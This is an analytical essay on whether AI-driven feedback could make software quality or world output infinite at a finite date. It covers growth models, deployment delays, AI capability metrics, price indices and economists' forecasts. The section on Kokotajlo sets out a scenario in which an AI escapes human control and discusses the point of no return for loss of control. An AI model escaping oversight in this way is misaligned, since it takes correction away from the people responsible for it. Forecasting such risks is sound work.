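Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The gains are enormous, but the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … years, has no limit, so there is no blow-up date. Now suppose the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is slightly shorter, and adds only 1/n to A. Both conditions hold because the total time is finite and A still grows without limit, so A becomes infinite after about 101 years. Any minimum length for a round, even one second, rules out a blow-up date.

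### Why shrinking doubling times don't prove a finite date

With one round a year, the first five rounds in the table above contain 1, 1.6, 2.8, 5.4 and 10.8 doublings. Dividing each year by the number of doublings in it gives doubling times of 12, 7.6, 4.3, 2.2 and 1.1 months. They roughly halve each time, much like the doubling times of the original hyperbola, and approach zero.

There is still no finite date, because each doubling time in this list applies to more doublings than the one before. The fifth year has about eleven doublings of 1.1 months each, which together take the whole year, as the single doubling of the first year did. On the hyperbola, each doubling time applies to only one doubling, so the times add up to a finite total. Falling doubling times alone are not enough to tell the two cases apart, because the length of the rounds also matters.

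Ord also gives a case without rounds, in which a measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, capability grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. The first four doublings take 3.7, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.0 months, and the hundredth takes less than a week, but capability remains finite at every date.

In continuous models, growth that is faster than exponential but has no finite date needs a rather special growth law, such as the A × log A mentioned earlier. Ord thinks this law could arise if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had preferred the same law because it avoids an infinity. But even a weak tendency for ideas to get harder to find could push growth out of this narrow zone. When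 feedback happens in rounds, growth of this kind needs no special law, and Ord considers it the default.

Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a blow-up unless one already knows the form of the growth law. Rising returns to research are some evidence for a blow-up. Knowing how quickly generation times are falling, and how much further they could fall, would also help. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

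### Rounds that halve

Ord's example of rounds that do shrink fast enough comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who wrote about the future pace of AI in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Suppose AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of computing speed takes them two years. They then run on computers that are twice as fast and do the same work in one year, then in six months, and so on. The total is

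2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

and computing speed becomes infinite at the end of it.

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec later showed that the total time can be finite even if the machines' speed doesn't grow exponentially. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 2, 0.5, 0.22 years and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the rounds take 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5 years and so on, and the total grows without limit.

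Ord points to several practical obstacles, including the time needed to produce each new generation of chips. If designing and making a generation takes at least three months, the first four rounds still take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, but every later round also takes 0.25 years. Growth then becomes exponential, with a doubling time of three months. At the end of year four, when Solomonoff's computers would be infinitely fast, computers with this limit are 32 times as fast as at the start. A year later they are 512 times as fast.

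Ord finds a similar course plausible for AI in general. At first, human researchers improve AI at a steady exponential rate. Automation then shortens each round of improvement, and growth accelerates. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a second, much faster exponential, then levels off as AI approaches a limit on its capability. A hyperbola could fit the period of shortening rounds quite well and then fail long before its blow-up date.

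### A fixed delay in AI research

Li and colleagues study a related problem in GovAI's model of AI software. In the original model, better software improves the AI workforce immediately. They assume instead that it takes D months to deploy, so that today's AI researchers run on the software of D months ago:

dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1−β) × (k × A(t − D))^λ

Any fixed delay of D months removes the blow-up date, however large the returns ratio is. The software of the previous D months already determines how much research AI can do in the next D months. This amount is finite, so the progress it produces is finite too.

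The next table shows the effect of a three-month delay, using GovAI's central estimates. It assumes that software quality is still doubling every 4.5 months when full automation begins. The doubling times are calculated from the current growth rate.

| Months since full automation | Software quality without delay | Software quality with delay | Doubling time with delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
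| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 26 | 12 | 2.6 |
| 16.7 | infinite | 49 | 2.0 |
| 24 | – | 1,300 | 1.2 |

With the delay, software improves 49-fold in the time it would otherwise have taken to become infinitely good. It also keeps accelerating. Li and colleagues show that in the long run the logarithm of software quality doubles about every 6.4 months, so the number of completed doublings in quality also doubles in that time.

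By contrast, a permanent cut in research effort only postpones the date. If AI companies always assigned half of their AI researchers to other work, the blow-up in this example would come after 44 months instead of 16.7. The result about delays doesn't cover a system that has a second feedback channel with no delay, because the proof requires all the AI labour to run on delayed software.

Training a new model from scratch takes time, which Tom Davidson expects to slow the acceleration but not stop it. He examines this delay in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls a rough research note. In his simulations, the explosion takes about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. Unless the parameters are very extreme, the explosion lasts more than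 ten months in the first case and more than seven in the second.

Davidson's simpler theoretical analysis gives a smaller slowdown because he assumes that training runs are already very short when the simulation would begin. Ord doubts that training runs can keep getting shorter indefinitely. If he is right, growth could still accelerate despite retraining, as Davidson expects, but it could not become infinite at a finite date.

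### When improvements arrive at random

Separate steps don't remove the finite date if the time between them keeps shrinking fast enough. Li and colleagues show this with a version of the software model in which research advances through individual improvements. Each improvement arrives after a random wait and multiplies software quality, A, by the same factor. The average wait is proportional to A^(−0.39), so it shortens as quality rises. The 0.39 is the acceleration exponent from GovAI's central estimates.

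If each improvement doubles software quality, every wait is on average 0.76 times as long as the one before. The waits have a finite sum, so Ord's first condition holds and the model blows up. But the date is now uncertain, even for someone who knows every parameter exactly. The table gives the spread for improvements of different sizes, starting from the same growth rate as before. (Its last two columns concern a test that Li and colleagues devised for telling acceleration from steady growth.)

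| Size of each improvement | Average time to blow-up (months) | 5% to 95% range (months) | Improvements needed to detect acceleration | Average time left by then (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | 130 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 30 | 5.6 |
| Twofold | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 9 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 5 | 0.3 |

When progress comes from many small improvements, the waits between them average out, so the date is fairly predictable. When it depends on a few large ones, a single long wait near the start can delay the date by a year or more. Nobody knows which row is closest to reality, because the size of an improvement is a free parameter with no direct counterpart in the data.

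As the date approaches, the forecast becomes more precise in calendar time, but not in proportion to the time left. If improvements are twofold and the next doubling should take 4.5 months, the blow-up is 19 months away on average, with a range of 9.7 to 31.9. When the next doubling should take one month, the average is 4.2 months and the range is 2.1 to 7.1, so the top of the range is still more than three times the bottom. This happens because each improvement speeds up everything that follows by the same factor, so the remaining process is always a faster copy of the whole.

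In the twofold case, a response that takes twelve months to prepare has a 95% chance of being ready in time only if it begins while the next doubling is still expected to take at least 5.6 months. The first doubling in GovAI's illustration takes 4.5 months, so even a response begun on the first day of full automation would start too late to have that chance.

### How soon anyone could tell

The test behind the last two columns compares two possibilities. Either improvements arrive at a constant average rate, which gives steady exponential growth, or each one raises the rate by a known percentage. An observer records the waits and decides once, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. If the percentage is small, the number of improvements needed is roughly

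n ≈ (12 × z²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3)

where z is 1.645 for a 5% error, and ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each improvement. For improvements of 10% and an exponent of 0.39, ℓ is 0.39 × ln 1.1, or 0.037. The formula gives 3.19 / 0.111, which is about 29. An exact calculation gives 30.

Thirty improvements of 10% make software about 17 times better and take a little over eleven months on average. By then, improvements arrive about three times as often as at the start. A single early wait is a poor guide, because random variation is much larger than the 3.7% change from one improvement to the next. Evidence builds up quickly later because the gap between the two possibilities widens with every improvement, but by then the average time left has fallen to 5.6 months.

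A real observer would do worse than the one in the test, who knows the starting rate and how strong the acceleration would be, and sees every improvement when it happens. Li and colleagues think that an unknown starting rate would raise the number of observations needed by about 60%, though they have not proved this. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations would be enough. Real improvements are also hard to count. For example, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model in October 2026, and the maintainers withdrew three the next day because of a sign error.

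These numbers, like Li and colleagues' blow-up dates, are illustrations, not forecasts. The test also checks only whether progress is accelerating. Growth with a three-month deployment delay accelerates too but has no blow-up date, so even a correct alarm would not show whether growth has a finite blow-up date.

### Minimum rounds in the real economy

For real output, the important question is which rounds have a minimum length. In Ord's examples, an AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, developing a better way to train models takes months, and a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. He expects automation to shorten all of these considerably, but thinks each will eventually reach a minimum length. The fastest rounds improve only a small part of the system, so repeating them would probably soon stop producing gains if everything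 else stayed the same.

Much of the wider economy's output depends on slower loops because factories take years to build. New techniques also spread slowly if firms need new equipment or have to reorganise their work. Better AI could shorten these delays without eliminating them.

Roodman's line shows which doublings in a forecast depend on ignoring delays. Suppose that extra output takes three years (an illustration, not an estimate) to become working factories, chips and know-how, so growth each year depends on the size of the economy three years earlier. Growth starts in 2019 at the line's 6.5%, and the exponent remains 0.55.

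| Doubling after 2019 | Length on Roodman's line (years) | Length with a three-year delay (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| 2nd | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| 3rd | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| 4th | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 5th | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 6th | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The delay hardly affects the first doubling but makes the seventh more than 50% longer. A forecaster can therefore ignore it for doublings that take much longer than three years, but the final, ever shorter doublings depend on feedback being nearly instant. Doublings can still become shorter than the delay, because a large economy can build many factories at the same time.

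With the delay, output no longer becomes infinite in 2047. It is about 60 times its 2019 level that year and is growing by around 50% a year. Growth passes 30% late in 2043, compared with 2040 without the delay. Someone who accepted Roodman's growth law would therefore have to prepare for almost the same economy until the early 2040s, whether or not the model has a blow-up date.

Defenders of rapid AI progress make the same reply about AI itself. Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a model in which software eventually reaches a limit, so it never becomes infinitely good. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* still estimates a 60% chance that, if AI could fully automate AI research, more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year. Ord agrees that removing the infinity doesn't make the process safe or slow. If AI made research ten times faster and changed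 nothing else, a decade of progress would take a year, and the growth curve would keep the same shape.

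## Whether AI capability growth becomes growth in real output

Even if AI made a decade of progress in a single year, real output growth would not necessarily change that year. AI raises real output only when people use it to produce more and statisticians count what they produce. Forecasters can easily overlook these conditions because several things connected with AI double within months and look like parts of one trend.

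### Four series and their doubling times

METR's task horizon, the best-known measure of AI capability, is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) says the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that the horizon has reached about one working week and doubles every 3.6 months.

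| Series | Latest figure | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability (METR's task horizon) | About one working week | 3.6 months |
| AI research efficiency (what software achieves with a given amount of computing) | Grows 2.5-fold to tenfold a year | 3.6 to 9 months |
| AI company revenue (Anthropic) | $11.6 billion in April to June 2026, up from $787 million a year earlier | 3.1 months |
| World real output | Expected growth of 3.1% in 2026 | Nearly 23 years |

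The efficiency range comes from estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. The revenue figures come from The Tribune's report on Anthropic's October IPO filing, *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*.

Even within AI, doubling times vary widely depending on the indicator. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve indicators with doubling times from 3.3 to 37 months. The fastest is the shrinking size of the smallest model that can reach a set test score, and the slowest is the number of new industrial robots in China. The paper includes only series that an exponential curve fitted reasonably well, so an indicator that had stalled would have been excluded.

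They also infer that AI becomes over three times as capable each year, because the horizon doubled every seven months on average from 2019 to 2025. But the horizon measures task length, and a model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as useful. A firm whose work consists of one-hour tasks gains nothing when the horizon rises from one week to two, and one with three-month projects may gain nothing until the horizon is much longer.

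Most of METR's tasks have also had answers that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often AI agents working alone succeed at the company's real research tasks. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied by type of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

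If the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time a task doubles in length, these rates roughly imply that OpenAI's 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours in seven months, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, though this estimate is weaker because tasks that short lie well outside the range OpenAI reported. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* likewise finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. An employer who needs reliable work may therefore see much slower progress than one who can check and discard failures.

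Research efficiency doesn't convert directly into output either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to study how much AI speeds up AI research. According to Infobae's summary in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. In informal polls, staff had said the newest model let them work up to twelve times faster. METR considered those answers very weak evidence, partly because faster individual work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. An economy has many more steps between one person's task and the final product than an AI company does.

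Better software can also reduce revenue. If efficiency doubles and competition halves the price, an AI company's revenue stays the same only if customers use twice as much. Anthropic's customers have so far increased their use very quickly. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports that the company's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times that of a year earlier. These figures imply doubling times of 3.7, 3.4 and 3.1 months, so the growth has been superexponential.

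That pace can't continue for long. Anthropic estimates that knowledge workers produced over $40 trillion of value in 2025. If its revenue kept doubling every 3.1 months, it would reach that amount in about two and a half years. Before then, either its growth would have to slow or the world economy would have to grow enormously faster. The revenue record doesn't show which will happen, since one firm can grow by taking customers from others, and a small firm can grow by almost any factor.

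AI revenue can also grow without adding to output. Suppose a law firm pays $1 million for AI, spends $1 million less on paralegals and handles the same cases at the same prices. The AI company gains $1 million of revenue, but the legal services counted in GDP are unchanged. The economy grows only if the paralegals or the AI produce something extra. Adding up the revenues of AI companies and their suppliers would also count many dollars twice, because much of what an AI company pays for computing is its suppliers' revenue. Anthropic, for example, spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

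### How a price index turns cheaper goods into real output

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing total spending by a price index, which measures how the price of a collection of goods has changed. The simplest index uses a fixed basket of goods. Suppose the basket costs $100, made up of $50 for goods AI can make cheaply and $50 for everything else. If the AI-made goods become ten times cheaper, the basket costs $55, and $100 buys 1.8 baskets. If they become 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50, and $100 buys just under two.

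The thousandfold difference between those two price falls adds only 10% to the number of baskets. Bottlenecks limit production in the same way, but here the limit comes from how the index adds goods together. People in one case might have slightly better computers while people in the other have almost free expert advice on everything, and a test based on when output doubles could fail to distinguish the two cases.

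People usually buy more of a product when it gets cheaper, so many statistical agencies use a chained index instead of a fixed basket. They compare each year with the one before, update the weights to match what people now buy, and multiply the yearly changes together. A product's effect on growth then depends on its current share of spending. If people spend 1% of their money on AI services and the quantity they buy rises by 20%, that adds about 0.2% to total output.

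The next table applies this to the same price falls, spread over many years, with total spending held constant. The elasticity of substitution here describes buyers' choices instead of producers'.

| How people respond | Elasticity | Real output if half becomes 10 times cheaper | Real output if half becomes 10,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy both halves in fixed proportions | 0 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
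| Spend a falling share on the cheaper half | 0.5 | 2.3 times | 3.9 times |
| Keep spending half on each | 1 | 3.2 times | 100 times |
| Spend a rising share on the cheaper half | 2 | 5.5 times | 5,000 times |

A chained index can record enormous growth, but only if people keep spending money on the goods that have become cheap. If AI services become nearly free and people hardly use more of them, their weight in the index falls to almost zero, however fast they continue to improve.

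Sudden price changes also make output growth hard to measure. In the third row, people keep spending $50 on each half. If the 10,000-fold price fall happened within a single year, they would buy 10,000 times as much of the cheap half. Output would rise 5,000-fold at last year's prices but only double at this year's. American statisticians take the geometric mean of the two figures, which here gives 100-fold growth. The choice between them hardly matters in ordinary years, when they are close together, but it would largely determine the growth rate in the kind of year that growth models place just before a blow-up date.

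### New and free products

A price index compares a product's prices over time, but a new product has no price from the year before. Statisticians usually add it to the index after people have started buying it, so the index misses the gain from its introduction. Improvements to existing products are also hard to measure. For example, an AI subscription might stay at the same price while the model progresses from hour-long tasks to week-long ones. A statistician who treats it as the same product would record no growth, while one who counts hours of human work per dollar would record a 40-fold increase. Neither figure is obviously right, because the model has improved but most subscribers won't have 40 times as much work for it to do.

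Free products add nothing to GDP except through the advertising or other sales that pay for them. If someone uses a free chatbot to write a will instead of paying a lawyer $500, measured spending falls by $500. If they then spend the $500 on something else, GDP returns to its old level, even though they now have both the will and whatever they bought.

Both problems tend to make measured growth too low, but they could hide explosive growth only for a short time, because people would notice the widening gap. If true growth were 30% a year while the official figure stayed at 3%, the statistics would miss half of everything produced after three years and nine tenths after ten.

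### The case against GDP as a warning sign

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks people who study AI risk pay too much attention to world output. In his view, the important date for them is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He argues that this could well come before growth rises noticeably, which he defines as reaching about 9% a year or more.

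His argument starts from the fact that AI progress would cause faster growth. Some AI abilities would raise output after a delay. Some abilities, perhaps different ones, would lead to a loss of control, also after a delay. The rise in output and the loss of control would coincide only if both the abilities and the delays were similar, and he thinks anyone who expects this should explain why. He compares using GDP to forecast AI with using global temperature to forecast how much coal and oil people will burn.

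Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. Gross world product (GWP) was still on roughly its old path, and its growth took off only around 1850. Someone watching GWP for signs of a major shift in power would have noticed it more than a century late. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies, and the conquests took about two centuries. But the example does show a general weakness of GWP, which can stay the same while control over output changes hands because it adds up everyone's output.

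Kokotajlo makes a similar objection to measuring takeoff by GDP. Christiano's test does this by checking whether output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one year. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, weaker AI systems improve for years and alarm everyone, but firms adopt them so slowly that output barely responds. When much stronger systems arrive, growth jumps from 3% to 300% without passing through 30%. The economy fails Christiano's test even though AI developed gradually and gave plenty of warning.

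In the opposite scenario, a government takes over the country's largest computing centres and suddenly produces an AI that is as capable as a person and costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI escapes human control but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. Output later doubles over four years before it doubles over one, so the economy passes the test even though people had almost no warning. Kokotajlo would judge takeoff by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether smaller accidents have alerted people and how many groups have powerful AI.

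According to Kokotajlo, Christiano was not persuaded and still expected growth to rise first. One of his reasons was that AI products have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so firms could use one generation for months or years before a substantially better one appears. The history of earlier technologies fits Kokotajlo's view better. Economists have found that inventions such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo required costly reorganisation, which could lower output at first.

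GDP still has advantages over measures of AI capability. Governments publish it regularly, and economists can compare it across countries and, more roughly, across centuries. It is also hard to fake, because the same production should appear in figures for spending, incomes and trade, which different people collect. GDP also has no upper limit, whereas METR has had to add longer tasks to its tests as models have improved.

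Economic growth can be measured without any one company's permission, but the best evidence about AI research is often secret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about the company, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement of evidence that only a few people have seen.

These advantages don't answer Kokotajlo's point about timing. A reliable measure that changes too late can't serve as a warning, so ordinary GDP growth in 2026 is weak evidence that AI poses no danger. Predicting when AI might become uncontrollable requires other evidence. But his argument doesn't make GDP a bad measure of economic growth, and forecasting how fast real output will double still requires looking at real output.

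### How scenarios get their growth rates

Many descriptions of the future with AI include no path for GDP. O'Neill and colleagues created paths for five such published scenarios to show how widely expectations differ, though their main concern is the social and environmental dangers of developing AI in an economy that aims for endless growth. They start each path from the 1950–2024 trend of 2.07% a year in world GDP per person, a doubling time of 34 years, and then change the growth rate to suit the scenario.

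| Scenario | Basis for the growth rate | Growth rate in the path | Doubling time at that rate (years) | GDP per person in 2050 (2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Leopold Aschenbrenner's statement about what is possible | 30% from 2028 | 2.6 | 490 |
| Baseline AGI | A model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh | Rises to 18% by 2045 | 4.2 | 15 |
| Widespread adoption | Goldman Sachs' ten-year estimate | 2.7% until 2035, then 2.07% | 26, then 34 | 1.8 |
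| Modest growth | Daron Acemoglu's ten-year estimate | 2.2% | 32 | 1.7 |
| Human extinction | O'Neill and colleagues' own assumption | As in Baseline AGI until 2030, then zero output | – | 0 |

Only the 18% comes from a growth model. In Korinek and Suh's scenario, capital becomes a perfect substitute for labour over twenty years, so growth ends up fast but steady, as in the earlier example of machines that need no operators. O'Neill and colleagues took the start and end rates from the model, but drew a straight line between them and chose 2026 as the first year.

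O'Neill and colleagues took their 30% growth rate from the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, in which Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more, and quite possibly several doublings a year. Their scenario has a step of 15% in 2027, then a constant 30% until 2050. Output per person rises 490-fold, with a steady doubling time of 2.6 years. Aschenbrenner's several doublings a year would mean doubling times of six months or less. Although the scenario describes an explosion, its modelled growth is an ordinary exponential after 2028.

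The two lower estimates come from productivity calculations, but using them in the paths requires further assumptions. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could raise world GDP by 7% over ten years, and the path based on this estimate then returns to the old trend. Acemoglu estimated a gain of roughly 1% to 1.5% over ten years for the United States. O'Neill and colleagues applied the midpoint of that range to the whole world and let the extra growth continue after the ten years. These treatments of the later years are assumptions, though the difference is small here.

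In their human extinction scenario, growth rises from 2% to a little over 5% by 2030, and output falls to zero in 2031. They quote Eliezer Yudkowsky's expectation that growth stays at 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies, but the quotation includes neither the rise nor the date.

O'Neill and colleagues state these rules openly, so readers can easily check them. A chart of the five paths could mislead readers by making them all look equally precise. None of the paths is hyperbolic, since each either settles at a constant growth rate or ends. They therefore offer no evidence about whether doubling times would keep getting shorter.

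### Estimates of AI's effect on output

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) reviews several estimates of how much AI will add to productivity or output. Acemoglu's is the lowest, because he judges that most of the tasks AI can currently do have low value or that AI can't yet do them reliably. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel make more generous assumptions about adoption and about how many tasks are profitable to automate. Filippucci, Gal and Schief account for industries that AI hardly affects, which limit the total gain. The paper also covers estimates from the OECD and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania.

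The last column adds each estimate to world growth of 3% a year, at which output doubles in 23.4 years. These sums only give a sense of scale, because the estimates are for particular countries and mostly cover about ten years.

| Estimate | AI's effect | World output would double in (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 percentage points a year | 22.9 |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | Output 1.5% higher by 2035, or about 0.15 points a year | 22.4 |
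| Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024 | 0.25 to 0.6 points a year | 19.6 to 21.7 |
| OECD, 2025 | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year | 16.5 to 20.7 |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.5 to 1.3 points a year | 16.5 to 20.1 |

The highest estimates are nearly twenty times the lowest, but even they shorten the doubling time by only seven years, which is far from explosive growth. However, these are forecasts, and the ones based on a list of tasks depend on what AI could do when the list was made. Aghion and Bunel used tasks that GPT-4, a model from 2023, could perform with additional software. They also expect the gains to be temporary unless AI automates the production of ideas. Such an estimate leaves out AI that does research, so it can't rule out explosive growth caused by that kind of AI.

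Measurements of AI's effects so far are less clear. Karger and colleagues conclude that AI may already be affecting some groups of workers, but that its effect on the whole economy is hard to separate from normal ups and downs. This agrees with the Stanford indicators described earlier, which showed no sign of a transformation in output growth.

Spending on AI can raise GDP before AI makes anyone more productive. A new data centre counts as output while people are building it, whether or not its computers go on to do anything useful. O'Neill and colleagues estimate that private investment in AI doubled about every 27 months from 2013 to 2024. If such investment rises from 1% of output to 2% in a year, and doesn't replace other spending, it adds about one percentage point to that year's growth. To add another point the next year, it has to rise to about 3%. If it stays at 2%, the boost to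 growth ends. A temporary construction boom can therefore be mistaken for the start of an acceleration. Evidence that AI itself is raising output would be more production from the same labour and capital.

### What economists and forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues also surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Participants forecast US growth twice, first using their own expectations about AI and then assuming rapid AI progress.

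In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and does this work as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Robots can assist in any home or factory. The scenario describes what AI can do, and participants had to judge how widely people would use it. Economists gave the scenario a 14% chance on average, and superforecasters gave it slightly less.

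| Group | Growth 2025–29, own expectations | Growth 2025–29, rapid AI | Growth 2045–49, own expectations | Growth 2045–49, rapid AI | Doubling time at the rapid 2045–49 rate (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 20 |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 13 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 18 |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 16 |

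These figures are medians. The typical economist's 80% range for annual growth in 2045–49 under rapid progress was 1% to 7%, or doubling times from 70 years down to 10. The typical AI expert's range was 2.3% to 9.3%. Some AI experts forecast growth well above 10%, but Karger and colleagues capped forecasts at 10% when they combined each group's full distributions. The combined distributions therefore can't show how likely anyone thought explosive growth was.

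In many economic models, growth becomes explosive when AI fully replaces human labour, and AI in the rapid scenario comes close to doing so. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour. The median economist in the survey expects growth similar to that of the 1990s. Part of this gap comes from the different dates of the forecasts, but most of it comes from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about these economic effects contributed more to the differences between experts' long-run forecasts than disagreement about how fast AI would improve.

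*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, describes what the economists thought could limit growth. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after they came into wide use. Power stations and data centres take years to build, and some work will still depend on people. Economists also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and the possibility that many people would stop working, which would reduce output. Those who predicted the fastest growth by 2030 tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these limits. Some thought US GDP might no longer be a relevant measure in such a world.

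The economists' arguments are good reasons to expect a delay, but weaker reasons to expect growth of 3.5% twenty years later, when there would have been time to build the power stations. The argument that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth has a similar weakness, since none has had machines that could do most human work. But the models that predict explosive growth generally leave out wars, regulation and people's preference for dealing with other people.

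Only 147 of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and only two of the economists in the final sample came from the group the researchers had selected as especially well known. Adjusting the economists' results for experience and location made little difference, but the researchers couldn't adjust for every way respondents might differ from non-respondents. The survey also closed before Anthropic's revenue reached its 2026 level and before METR measured time horizons of a week.

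Early growth figures may not settle the matter either. If economists' forecasts are right, the US economy at the end of 2029 would be only about 4% larger with rapid AI progress than in their ordinary forecast. An unexpected recession or boom could easily produce a difference that large.
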